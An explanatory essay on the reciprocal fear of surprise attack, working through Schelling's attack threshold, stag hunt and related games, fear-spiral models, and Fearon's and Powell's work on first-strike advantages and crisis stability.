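# Reciprocal fear of surprise attack: when striking first looks safest, and what worst-case planning machines change

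## The choice between striking first and waiting

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack arises when two armed sides both prefer peace, yet each may attack because it fears that the other is about to. The standard example comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But whoever fires first is more likely to survive, so either may shoot if he thinks that the other means to, or that the other expects him to. Schelling pointed out that "self-defence" becomes ambiguous when the only danger to each man is the other man's self-defence.

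The same problem can arise without guns. Two business partners may each be slightly tempted to run off with the firm's money, suspect the other of the same, and know that the other suspects him. When the police close in on a gang, its members may kill those who might inform, and those in danger may inform to save their lives. Schelling treated all of these as one problem, in which a temptation too weak to make anyone act by itself might grow with suspicion until somebody acts.

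He first set it out in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In it he asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still fall victim to it. The paper became a chapter of the 1960 book. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of the idea, connects the paper's timing with the bomber alerts of those months. By October 1957 the US Strategic Air Command was putting up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert, so that a Soviet surprise attack would not catch them on the ground. But these bombers could also take off on a false alarm. In April 1958 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, asked whether the Soviets might mistake such a flight for a real attack and launch their own weapons. The same month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei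 Gromyko, described a scenario in which two bomber fleets met over the Arctic and each took the other as proof that war had begun. By Wilson's account, Schelling worried about a war that neither side wanted, because he thought the harm of nuclear war so far outweighed any gain that neither superpower was likely to choose one.

### Schelling's game and the attack threshold

Schelling reduced the predicament to a game in which each side chooses once whether to attack or wait, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the payoffs to the side choosing the row. The other side faces an identical table.

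| | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 1 | −h |
| **Attack** | h | 0 |

Peace is worth 1 to each side. Striking a side that waits is worth h, the value of winning a war by surprise, and being struck while waiting is worth minus h. If both strike, the resulting war is worth 0 to each, which amounts to an even chance of winning or losing. The first-strike advantage is the difference in value between striking first and being struck first, or 2h.

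If h is below 1, even a perfectly successful surprise attack is worth less than no war, so a side that felt sure the other would wait would wait too. The only reason either side could then have for attacking is what it expects the other to do.

So suppose that a side puts the probability of an attack by the other at P. Its expected payoffs are:

- from attacking: P × 0 + (1 − P) × h = h − Ph
- from waiting: P × (−h) + (1 − P) × 1 = 1 − P − Ph

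The term Ph appears in both lines and cancels. Attacking has the higher expected payoff when h is greater than 1 − P, which is to say when

P > 1 − h.

Schelling's own illustration used h = 0.5, which puts this attack threshold at 50%. A side that sees a 40% chance of attack gets 0.4 from waiting and 0.3 from striking, so it waits. At 60%, it gets 0.1 from waiting and 0.2 from striking, so it strikes. With h = 0.9, the threshold falls to 10%. A side that sees only a 20% chance of attack should then strike, because it gets 0.72 from striking and 0.62 from waiting, even though peace is still the outcome it likes best.

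Schelling gave the general rule in a footnote, by comparing two mistakes. A side that strikes an opponent who would have waited loses the difference between peace and a successful surprise, here 1 − h. A side that waits when its opponent attacks loses the difference between a war in which both strike and one in which it is caught unprepared, here h. Striking is the better choice when the odds of being attacked, P to 1 − P, exceed the first loss divided by the second. For h = 0.9, the threshold is odds of one to nine, which is the same 10% probability.

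The general rule is useful because real payoffs are rarely so symmetrical. Suppose a successful surprise is still worth 0.5, but the side caught waiting gets −9 instead of −0.5 because the blow would destroy its forces and leave it at the attacker's mercy. The threshold then drops from 50% to about 5%, even though that side expects to gain no more from victory than before, because being caught would be so much worse.

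Conversely, if a side that waits and gets hit ends up no worse off than in a war in which both strike, it loses nothing by having waited, and no amount of fear gives it a reason to strike first. The political scientist Robert Jervis built much of his account of the "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to be safe make others less safe, around differences of this kind. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that where defence has the advantage, a state that fears attack prepares to defend itself, since attacking would waste its forces. A state that a surprise attack cannot destroy also need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat.

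### Why peace and mutual attack can both last

An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side would gain by switching alone. When h is between 0 and 1, Schelling's game has two, leaving aside cases in which the sides choose at random. In one, both sides wait, and a side that switched to attack would drop from 1 to h. In the other, both attack, and a side that switched to waiting would drop from 0 to minus h. Both sides do better if both wait, but if each expects the other to attack, neither has a reason to wait.

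Schelling assumed that players who both see peace as the best outcome for both will choose it. He admitted that this is questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, because each player may then doubt that the other will hold back. Game theorists have a stricter test called risk dominance. In a symmetrical game like this one, it selects the choice that does better if each side assumes the other is equally likely to attack or wait. Applied to Schelling's payoffs, the formula in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) makes peace risk-dominant when h is below 0.5 and mutual attack risk-dominant when h is above 0.5, although both sides would still prefer peace.

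### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma and chicken

Schelling's game with h below 1 is a stag hunt, a game in which both sides like mutual restraint best, but a side that holds back suffers if the other attacks. The name comes from Rousseau's hunters, who can trap a stag only if every man stays at his post. Every hunter prefers venison, but one who doubts his neighbours will go after a passing rabbit, and then nobody else eats. Jervis observed that a hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal may leave his post even when he trusts the others a good deal. His starvation corresponds to the loss a side suffers if it waits and is attacked.

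The stag hunt is easy to confuse with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would gain from mutual restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two prisoners separately. If both keep silent, both get light sentences. A prisoner who accuses a silent partner goes free, and accusing is also better if the partner talks, so both accuse and get heavy sentences. Schelling's game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when h is above 1. The threshold 1 − h is then negative, and a side does best to strike even if it is certain that the other will wait. Jervis pointed out that the prisoner's dilemma contains both offensive and defensive reasons to attack, while the stag hunt contains only defensive ones.

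A high enough risk that each side will attack even after deciding to wait can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In a case Schelling worked through, with h at 0.5, that risk is 80% for each side, through irrationality, say, or because somebody sends off the bombers by mistake. If both decide to wait, each can expect only 0.04. Attacking an opponent who has decided to wait is worth 0.1, and attacking is also the better reply to an attack. Both therefore attack and get 0, although each would have got 0.04 if both had decided to wait.

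In chicken, the worst outcome is for both sides to attack. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of two countries that can each send soldiers into a disputed territory. If only one sends them, it gets the territory without a fight. If both do, they risk a war that would be worse than giving up the territory. A country that expects the other to be aggressive therefore has a reason to hold back. Schelling's payoffs cannot produce chicken for any positive h, because waiting while the other side strikes is always worse than both striking.

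| Game | One side's ranking of outcomes, best to worst | Effect of expecting an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both wait; strike a waiting side; both strike; be struck while waiting | Makes striking more attractive |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Strike a waiting side; both wait; both strike; be struck while waiting | None on the choice, since striking pays either way |
| Chicken | Strike a waiting side; both wait; be struck while waiting; both strike | Makes striking less attractive |

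These differences affect what an experiment can show. If people attack one another in an experiment with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, greed explains the result as well as fear does. The differences also affect whether a policy of reassurance works. In a stag hunt, a side that convinces its opponent it will wait removes the opponent's reason to strike. The same assurance changes nothing in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and in chicken it invites an attack.

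Governments seldom know which game they are in. Baliga and Sjöström note that a state with no hostile aims may be unable to rule out that its opponent is extremely hostile, or that the opponent believes the same of it. Officials can also draw up the payoff table incorrectly. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared a British line alone, a Russian line alone, and lines built by both, and on that basis favoured building. It left out the possibility that neither country would build, and without that outcome a stag hunt looks the same as a prisoner's dilemma.

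### Preemption and prevention

Preemption means striking because one believes the other side is about to strike, while prevention means striking now because one expects the other side to be stronger later. Only preemption fits Schelling's table, where a side preempts once its estimate of P passes the threshold. A government that launches a preventive war may put the chance of an attack this year at nearly zero, because it is comparing today's table with a worse one it expects to face in ten years.

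It is therefore harder to talk a government out of preventive war than out of preemption. Proof that the other side has no plan to attack this week removes the reason to preempt, but a government considering preventive war may accept the proof and attack anyway. Jervis explains that leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors to want it. Bismarck, whom he quotes, argued both sides. He once called preventive war "suicide from fear of death", but he also said that no government which thought war inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy pick the moment.

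Politicians tend to prefer the word "preemptive", because international law is more forgiving of a strike against an imminent attack. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, while negotiations were still going on, senior Israeli politicians called the operation preemptive and said they feared a future nuclear attack. The German broadcaster DW judged that "preventive" was more likely the correct legal term. *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran*, a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, found that the Israeli strikes and the later American ones resembled preventive war much more than self-defence.

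Later reporting on the same conflict is much closer to the example of the burglar on the stairs. Stephen N R, in *Israel was 'a step away' from attacking Iran*, reported Israeli security officials' fear that their own military preparations might trigger a preemptive Iranian strike. In October, Azizi (2026) wrote in *How the War in Iran Could Escalate* that Tehran, fearing a US attack, could strike first. The fit is imperfect because a conflict is already under way, so restraint no longer brings full peace and the top left corner of the table is worth less than 1. A mistaken attack therefore loses less, which lowers the threshold further.

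Few people dispute the simple arithmetic behind the threshold, but they disagree about P. In the burglar story, fear itself seems to raise P, because each man's fear makes the other more afraid. It is disputed whether fear can grow this way without an outside cause, and Schelling found that in this game it cannot. A planner with no trustworthy estimate of P has a different problem. One proposal is to ignore P and follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Critics think this is how cautious people start wars. Another question is whether the answer changes when machines read the warnings and make the choice within seconds.

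## The view that fear alone can start a war

The idea that people who want peace may attack out of distrust is at least as old as *Leviathan* (1651), in which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes named three causes of quarrel: competition, glory and "diffidence", by which he meant distrust. He thought people were equal enough that the weakest could kill the strongest, by stealth or with help, so strength made nobody safe. The most reasonable protection was "anticipation", or overpowering others before they could do the same. Only a few people take pleasure in conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, but because of them, those who would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds" could not survive for long if they only defended themselves. Hobbes's rule was to seek peace where there was hope of it and otherwise to use every advantage of war. Baliga and Sjöström point out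 that this describes a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, because what a person should do depends on what he expects others to do.

States can frighten one another even when none of them wants conquest. In the security dilemma that Jervis described, even arms meant for defence alarm a state's neighbours. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. He overlooked the German colonies and merchant ships that the Royal Navy could seize. Leaders who think their own good intentions are obvious may also take the other side's alarm as evidence of guilt. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation that thought the treaty was aimed at it should remember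 that the guilty flee when no man pursues.

Jervis thought that such spirals depended partly on leaders' failure to understand them. If he was right, a clear-headed government could escape by recognising that its opponent was frightened too. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed that understanding may not be enough. Both sides in their model are rational, almost certainly prefer mutual restraint and understand each other's predicament, but under some conditions both are still certain to arm.

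### A game with hidden costs

The same model can describe a decision to attack. In the version that Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, set out, the sides choose as in Schelling's game, but with these payoffs to the side choosing the row:

| | The other side waits | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −d |
| **Attack** | m − c | −c |

Here m is the gain from attacking a side that waits, and d is the loss from waiting while the other side attacks. Baliga and Sjöström use m to measure greed and d to measure fear. They assume that m is smaller than d, because conflict destroys value. The cost of attacking, c, can differ between the sides and may include money, lost trade, trouble at home or a leader's moral qualms. Each side knows its own c but not the other's, although both know how likely each possible cost is.

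If the other side attacks with probability p, the expected payoffs are:

- from attacking: (1 − p)m − c
- from waiting: −pd

Attacking is therefore better when

c < m + p(d − m).

A side whose cost is below m attacks even if it is sure the other will wait. A side whose cost is above d never attacks, because attacking would cost it more than being attacked. A side whose cost is between m and d attacks only from fear. It would wait if it were sure of peace, but it attacks once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above a threshold that depends on its cost. With m = 0.1 and d = 0.9, for example, a side whose cost is 0.4 attacks once it puts that chance above 37.5%.

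In Schelling's game, each side's estimate of the danger came from outside the model. Here the estimate has to match what the other side would do, given all the costs it might have. This is how a small number of aggressive sides can affect everyone else.

### The spiral in numbers

Suppose m is 0.1, d is 0.9, and a side's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The 10% of sides with costs below 0.1 attack regardless. Every other side knows this, so it must allow for at least a 10% chance of attack. That raises the cutoff, the cost below which a side attacks, to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18.

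Sides with costs between 0.10 and 0.18 would have waited if they could have trusted the other side. Now they attack, which raises the chance of attack to 18% and the cutoff to 0.1 + 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.244. Each increase is four-fifths of the one before, so the cutoff levels off at 0.50. There, a 50% chance of attack produces a cutoff of 0.50, so no more sides switch from waiting to attacking.

The table compares this with a case in which costs run only from 0 to 0.9.

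| Step of reasoning | Costs from 0 to 1: cutoff | Share attacking | Costs from 0 to 0.9: cutoff | Share attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10% | 0.10 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 18% | 0.189 | 21% |
| 3 | 0.244 | 24% | 0.268 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.295 | 30% | 0.338 | 38% |
| End | 0.50 | 50% | 0.90 | 100% |

In the first case, 10% of all sides attack from greed and another 40% attack only from fear. If nobody attacked from fear, two sides drawn at random would both wait 81% of the time. With the fear spiral, that falls to 25%. The spiral requires no threatening move or false report, because the steps in the table are steps of reasoning that each side can complete before it acts.

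The spiral stops halfway because some sides never attack. Even if everybody is assumed to attack, sides with costs above 0.9 still wait. That cuts the chance of attack to 90% and the cutoff to 0.82, then to 0.756, and so on down to the same 0.50. Baliga and Sjöström describe this as a benign spiral that works against the vicious one.

When costs run only to 0.9, no side is sure to wait, so the benign spiral cannot start. About 11% attack regardless, and eventually everyone does. Removing the most peaceful tenth of sides has doubled the share that attacks. The same would happen with a smaller greedy share. If m were 0.01, only about 1% would attack regardless, but fear would still lead all the rest to attack.

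The loss from being caught waiting, d, also has a large effect. When costs run from 0 to 1, reducing d from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the share that attacks from a half to a third. This agrees with Jervis's judgement that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else.

### Where the spiral gets its force

The result depends on there being many sides for whom a little more fear is enough to change their choice. In their 2004 paper, Baliga and Sjöström call the exact requirement the multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the share of sides whose cost is at or below c. If F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, everyone attacks, however few attack from greed. Costs spread evenly between 0 and any figure below d meet the condition.

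The condition fails if sides with low costs are rare. If m stays at 0.1, d at 0.9 and all costs below 0.9, but only 5% of sides have costs below 0.5, spread evenly over that range, then 1% attack regardless. Fear of them raises the cutoff from 0.10 to about 0.109. Very few sides have costs between those two values, so the cutoff stops rising there, with 1.1% attacking. Mutual attack is still possible, because every side would attack if it were certain of being attacked, but the few greedy sides no longer force the others into it.

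The political scientist Andrew Kydd used a model with only two kinds of state, greedy ones and ones that want security. Baliga and Sjöström observe that no contagion occurs in this model. If greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm. The argument therefore depends on a long chain of slightly different sides, each frightened by the one before. It is hard to establish whether real governments form such a chain, because outsiders cannot see what a government believes it would lose by attacking.

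Baliga and Sjöström show that secrecy on both sides is just as necessary, because the contagion cannot take hold if even one side's cost is public. Suppose costs range from 0 to 0.9 and everyone knows that one side's cost is above about 0.19, as it would be 79% of the time. That side is better off waiting if only greedy opponents, who make up 11% of all opponents, would attack it. An opponent that is not greedy can work this out and wait too.

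Frightened sides can't rely on each other's declarations of intent, because every side, greedy or not, wants the other to wait and so has a reason to send whatever message sounds most reassuring. Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this when greedy sides are very rare. Before they act, both sides announce either "Hawk" or "Dove". The sides with the lowest and highest costs say "Dove", the first group to deceive and the second sincerely. Sides with fairly low costs say "Hawk", because they most want to know what the other will do. If both say "Hawk", neither attacks, since each can tell that the other isn't greedy. If one says "Hawk" and the other says "Dove", both attack. If both say "Dove", the sides with high costs wait and the deceivers attack.

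This works because the hawkish message takes the fairly tough sides out of the middle of the chain. A side that hears "Dove" may still be facing a deceiver, but not one of the fairly tough sides that fear of a deceiver would have driven to attack. When m is small enough, nearly every side has a high cost, and the chance of conflict falls from certainty to almost nothing. When m is large, greedy sides are common, and no message can make waiting safe.

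Fear can discourage aggression as well as encourage it. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two sides that can each try to seize more of a disputed territory. If war would bring small losses and moving first brings a large advantage, each side becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression. If war would bring large losses, the game becomes chicken, and fear makes a side hold back. But the second result assumes that a side can always avoid war by giving up land. Baliga and Sjöström note that if a surprise attack led to war automatically, fear might still increase aggression even when war would bring very large losses.

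### Fear between two nearly identical sides

The sides in the spiral are afraid because they might be very different. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) showed that two sides can face the same problem even when they are alike and know it. In their model, peace is worth the same to both sides in any given period, but each estimates that value slightly differently. Peace continues until either side attacks and starts a war.

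Lasting peace is worth V, striking first is worth F, war when both strike is worth W, and being struck while waiting is worth S, where F is higher than W and W is higher than S. If both sides knew V exactly, peace could last whenever V was at least F. How bad it was to be struck first would not matter, because neither side would expect it to happen.

Once the estimates differ, even slightly, S matters a great deal. Suppose that each side attacks if its estimate of the value of peace falls below some cutoff. A side whose estimate falls exactly on the cutoff knows that the other's estimate is about as likely to be a little lower as a little higher. It therefore faces roughly an even chance of attack, no matter how accurate both estimates are. Waiting gives it the average of V and S, while attacking gives it the average of F and W. It should wait only if

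V − F > W − S.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel call F − V the predatory motive, which is what a side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. The preemptive motive, W − S, is what it would gain by striking an opponent that is also striking. When both sides have exact knowledge, only the predatory motive decides whether peace can last. When their information differs slightly, a side that would lose by attacking a peaceful opponent may still attack because its preemptive motive is too strong.

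With Schelling's payoffs, peace survives small differences in information only when h is below 0.5. Risk dominance gave the same limit, but here it follows because a side at its cutoff faces even odds that the other will attack.

This distinction helps explain why weapons do not always deter. More weapons on both sides make war worse for everyone, including the side that starts it, which weakens the predatory motive. But they may hurt a side caught waiting much more than one that attacks, which strengthens the preemptive motive. The illustrative payoffs below, where lasting peace is worth 1, show how the balance can change twice.

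| | Light weapons | More destructive weapons | Extremely destructive weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike first (F) | 0.7 | 0.6 | −4.8 |
| Both strike (W) | 0.2 | 0 | −4.9 |
| Struck while waiting (S) | 0.1 | −0.6 | −5 |
| Value of peace needed (F + W − S) | 0.8 | 1.2 | −4.7 |
| Does peace survive? | Yes | No | Yes |

Striking first is worth less than peace in all three columns, so peace could last in each if both sides had exact knowledge. When their information differs slightly, peace fails in the middle column. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this might explain how the spread of semi-automatic weapons could have fuelled civil wars in Africa, as many people believe it did, while the nuclear powers avoided direct war during the Cold War. They do not test this explanation against data.

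The reassuring result for nuclear weapons also assumes that, when arsenals are very large, being struck first is hardly worse than a war in which both sides strike. If a first strike could destroy most of the other side's missiles before launch, the gap between W and S might remain wide. An arsenal like that would belong in the middle column, however destructive it was.

Unequal strength can help peace for a similar reason. A much stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side gains little by launching one, so both have less motive to preempt. But the stronger side's predatory motive grows. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that inequality therefore helps only if the weaker side keeps enough weapons to make conquest unattractive.

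Baliga and Sjöström doubt that many real conflicts fit a model in which each side is almost certain of the other's payoffs. Their argument assumes large, independent differences between the sides, while Chassang and Padro i Miquel's assumes that both sides can closely estimate something they share. Fear can determine the outcome in either case. But if the sides' payoffs are independent and each side knows the other's quite closely, both peace and mutual attack can remain possible, and fear alone does not determine which occurs.

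### Why long experience may not remove the fear

Governments that have dealt with each other for decades might be expected to find out which of them are dangerous. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, examined when this happens. They separate three kinds of ignorance:

- Mistrust is uncertainty about what the other side wants or can do. Sparta did not know whether the leaders of Athens really meant to dominate the Peloponnese.
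- Misperception is a mistaken view of what the other side did. Sparta might have taken a junior Athenian commander's aggression for official policy.
- Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the other side has seen or how far it now trusts you. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, most Americans thought this consistent with existing policy and China saw a serious escalation.

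Their basic model has normal sides, which prefer peace, and bad sides, which always attack. With Schelling's payoffs, peace is possible if the chance of facing a bad side is no higher than the attack threshold. All normal sides are alike, so fear can't spread step by step from those more ready to attack to those less ready.

They then let the sides meet repeatedly and take turns moving first. The side that moves second sees the other's move, but sometimes mistakes a peaceful move for a hostile one. Suppose h is 0.5, each side starts with a 10% suspicion that the other is bad, and 2% of peaceful moves look hostile. A normal side that moves first will then act peacefully as long as its suspicion stays below about 66%.

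Two normal sides always reach lasting peace in the end if both know whenever a misreading occurs. A side whose peaceful move has been misread understands why the other has turned hostile, so it does not take the hostility as proof of bad intentions. It can keep making peaceful moves until the other sees one correctly.

A single private misreading can trap two normal sides in permanent conflict. Suppose that A moves peacefully in the first round and B sees a hostile move. B's suspicion rises from 10% to about 85%, so B makes a hostile move when its turn comes to go first. A doesn't know that B misread the first move. Although A allows for that possibility, its own suspicion still rises to about 74%, and it turns hostile too. From then on, each side sees the hostility it expects and learns nothing more.

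Rarer mistakes can make this worse, because a side that sees a hostile-looking move has less reason to think it was a mistake. If 5% of peaceful moves looked hostile instead of 2%, A's suspicion would rise to only about 53%, and A would make another peaceful move.

Forgetting can end a conflict, but it does not prevent the next one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider two groups whose members live for a short time and know only the other group's latest move. A hostile move soon after a fresh start is strong evidence of a bad opponent, but this evidence weakens over time because there are more chances for a forgotten mistake to have started a feud. Eventually a normal group tries peace again whatever it has just seen. This happens every three rounds if 2% of peaceful moves are misread, and every 58 rounds if 0.1% are. As mistakes become rarer, conflicts start less often but last longer, so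 the share of time spent in conflict does not fall to zero.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky see something like this cycle in Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties fought repeated civil wars between the 1850s and the 1950s, separated by long periods of peace. They also quote Richard English, a historian of the Irish Republican Army, who observed that each side begins its account of a conflict with the other side's violence. Both examples fit the model, but neither separates the effect of fear from that of the parties' disagreements about who should govern.

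Acemoglu and Wolitzky's findings conflict with Kydd's conclusion that wars between states that only want security are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. They accept this conclusion for a single encounter but reject it for repeated encounters with short memories. Their result depends on each side caring only about the current round. A more patient government might risk a peaceful move to find out whether its opponent is bad.

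In the model, a side also gains nothing from surprise by moving first, because a hostile move always meets a hostile reply. That fits an arms build-up or a series of border incidents better than an attack that destroys the other side's forces, after which the victim may have no later round in which to learn that the attacker was only afraid.

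## The view that fear needs a real cause behind it

Schelling examined whether a small temptation to attack might grow as each side allowed for the other's suspicions, and found that it did not when both sides were rational and knew the odds. Unless some outside danger was already large enough to make one of them attack, their fear of each other changed nothing.

Schelling's first attempt was an endless list of suspicions, starting with the probability that the other side really wants to attack and the probability that it suspects the same of its opponent. Five suspicions of 10% each would combine into a 41% chance of attack. But he had no rule for deriving the later probabilities from the earlier ones, so a frightened planner could reach almost any total by adding more suspicions. He wanted a model in which each side's fear followed from what the other would actually do.

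### An all-or-nothing result

He therefore gave each side a fixed probability of attacking even after it had decided to wait, which might happen because of irrationality, an accidental launch, or a secret preference for war. Both sides know both probabilities. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, found it ironic that each side feared an irrational attack in game theory's first significant model of international conflict, since people often believe that game theory requires confidence in everyone's rationality.

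Suppose that h is 0.5 and each side has a 20% risk of attacking irrationally. If both decide to wait, the chance of peace is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Each side is as likely to surprise the other as to be surprised, so the two cancel and waiting is worth 0.64. A side that attacks an opponent who has decided to wait catches it unprepared 80% of the time, so attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. Since this is less than 0.64, both sides wait.

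The table compares this with two more dangerous cases. The first payoff in each pair is what a side gets if both decide to wait, and the second is what it gets by attacking instead.

| Risk of irrational attack | A's payoffs: wait, attack | B's payoffs: wait, attack | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20%, B 20% | 0.64, 0.40 | 0.64, 0.40 | Both wait |
| A 20%, B 80% | −0.14, 0.10 | 0.46, 0.40 | Both attack |
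| A 80%, B 80% | 0.04, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.10 | Both attack |

In the middle case, B would prefer to wait if A waited. But B is so likely to attack by mistake that A attacks in self-defence. B foresees this and attacks too.

Only the larger of the two risks matters. If it is below the attack threshold from the simple game (1 − h, or 50% here), both sides choose to wait, and if it is above, both attack. With both risks at 49%, at least one side attacks irrationally 74% of the time, but fear adds nothing to that figure. With both at 51%, war is certain.

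Even above the threshold, a side may not attack purely out of fear. It may also hope to catch its opponent unprepared, which Schelling saw as a small "impurity" in its self-defence. If A had no chance of surprising B, attacking would be worth 0 to A, and A would wait until the chance of B attacking reached about 67%. Between 50% and 67%, A attacks only because it might gain something by surprise.

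Schelling got the same kind of answer when the sides moved in turn. On the last move, a side that prefers peace waits, apart from its fixed risk of attacking irrationally. The other side, moving just before, knows this and can decide accordingly, and the same reasoning applies back to the first move. The irrational risks accumulate over the turns still to come, and Schelling compared the total with the same threshold. If each turn carries a 5% risk and h is 0.5, thirteen more turns by the opponent carry a total risk of 49%, and fourteen carry 51%. By his rule, the side with the first move waits in the shorter game and attacks at once in the longer one. The threshold should be somewhat lower here, because a side that attacks on its own turn always catches the other waiting, but each side's decision is still all or nothing.

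He also kept the total risk fixed while dividing it among more turns, and the number of turns made no difference. If each turn stands for another round of "he thinks I think", a longer chain of suspicion does not make war more likely.

All this depends on Schelling's assumption that two sides that both like peace best will choose it. With a 20% risk on each side, mutual attack is still an equilibrium. If each side thought the other equally likely to decide to attack or to wait, waiting would be worth 0.12 and attacking 0.20, so both would attack. The sides therefore need some confidence in each other's decisions as well as knowledge of the risks. Schelling thought conversation could provide this confidence, since two sides that agreed not to attack and checked that they understood each other would have no reason to cheat.

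### Why the sides do not make a deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should usually be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked what could stop rational governments from reaching one. He illustrated one answer with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. The prospect of meeting again doesn't help, because a gunslinger who trusts the other once may be dead by the next meeting.

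Fearon turned this into a condition for peace. Two states, A and B, can divide something they both want, such as a territory. Its total value is 1, and A's share is x. A wins a war with probability p<sub>f</sub> if it attacks first and p<sub>s</sub> if B does. War costs the two states C<sub>A</sub> and C<sub>B</sub>, measured on the same scale as the territory. Each state will keep to the division only if its share is worth more than attacking first:

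- for A: x > p<sub>f</sub> − C<sub>A</sub>
- for B: 1 − x > 1 − p<sub>s</sub> − C<sub>B</sub>, or x < p<sub>s</sub> + C<sub>B</sub>

Some value of x satisfies both conditions only if

p<sub>f</sub> − p<sub>s</sub> < C<sub>A</sub> + C<sub>B</sub>.

The left side is the first-strike advantage and the right side is the combined cost of war. Suppose the states are equally strong and war would cost each of them 0.15. If it makes no difference who attacks first, A can have any share of the territory from 35% to 65% without either state wanting to attack. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning to 60%, the range shrinks to between 45% and 55%. At 70%, neither state would keep the peace for less than 55%, and no division can give both that much. Both would still do better with an even split than with a war in which both strike, since that war is worth only 0.35 to each. But either could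 get 0.55 by attacking while the other kept the peace.

When equally strong states face the same costs and divide the territory evenly, Schelling's h equals the first-strike advantage divided by the combined cost of war. In the 60% case, this is 0.2 divided by 0.3, so h is about 0.67 and the attack threshold is about 33%. In the 70% case, h is 1.33 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Fearon's condition therefore shows when a deal is possible, but fear can still make that deal fail. An uneven deal is especially fragile. If A gets only 46% in the 60% case, peace is worth 0.01 more to A than a surprise attack, and A does better to attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above about 9%.

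Fearon argued that if both sides want peace and only need to be sure of each other, they should be able to settle this remaining problem by talking. He found it farfetched that two governments would fail to do so if that were the only problem. His argument is persuasive if each side knows that the other wants peace, but not if either might be secretly aggressive, as in the spiral models.

Fearon also doubted that first-strike advantages often rule out every possible deal. Before 1914, European leaders seem to have held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology. In the July crisis, military worries about who would strike first came late, and leaders weighed them against the political damage of looking like the aggressor. Fearon thought it more plausible that a first-strike advantage makes other causes of war worse. By narrowing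 the range of possible deals, it leaves less room for bluffing or mistakes about what the other side will accept.

Some advantages of attacking do not create this problem. If attacking first only reduces the losses and expense of a war, without improving the chance of winning, the range of deals both sides would accept narrows but never disappears. If offensive weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, governments that care mainly about survival may become less willing to fight.

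Powell (2006) treated the first-strike problem as a sudden shift in power. By Leventoğlu and Slantchev's account of his argument, a state that does not strike first gives its opponent the advantage, so preemption works like preventive war, except that the state expects to lose power within moments instead of years. But they object that the theory does not explain how such wars end. Unless one side completely destroys the other, which is very rare, the two sides still face the same problem of trust that made them fight.

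### When a side can back down

In Schelling's model, each side can only attack or wait, but a government in a crisis can usually back down as well. Suppose two nuclear powers are in a dispute, and one of them values getting through it without war or concessions at 0, backing down at −10, striking first and suffering retaliation at −90, and being struck first at −100. If it can only strike or wait, it should strike when it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 90%. If it can also back down, which is much less bad than striking, it should strike only when it thinks the chance of being attacked even after backing down is above about 89%.

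In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) questioned the usual argument that a first strike can become the least bad choice when war seems likely enough. He identified four general conditions under which a crisis is completely stable even though striking first is an advantage. He concluded that strategists had paid too much attention to that advantage, because stability depends on how it combines with several other factors.

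In the large class of games that meet the result's conditions, the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero. But one condition is that there are only two nuclear superpowers. Powell (1990), in the book chapter *Stability and the lack of control*, considered cases with more than two. With M superpowers, the crisis is still completely stable as long as each would strike first only if it thought war was more than (M − 1)/M likely. This threshold is 67% for three powers and 80% for five.

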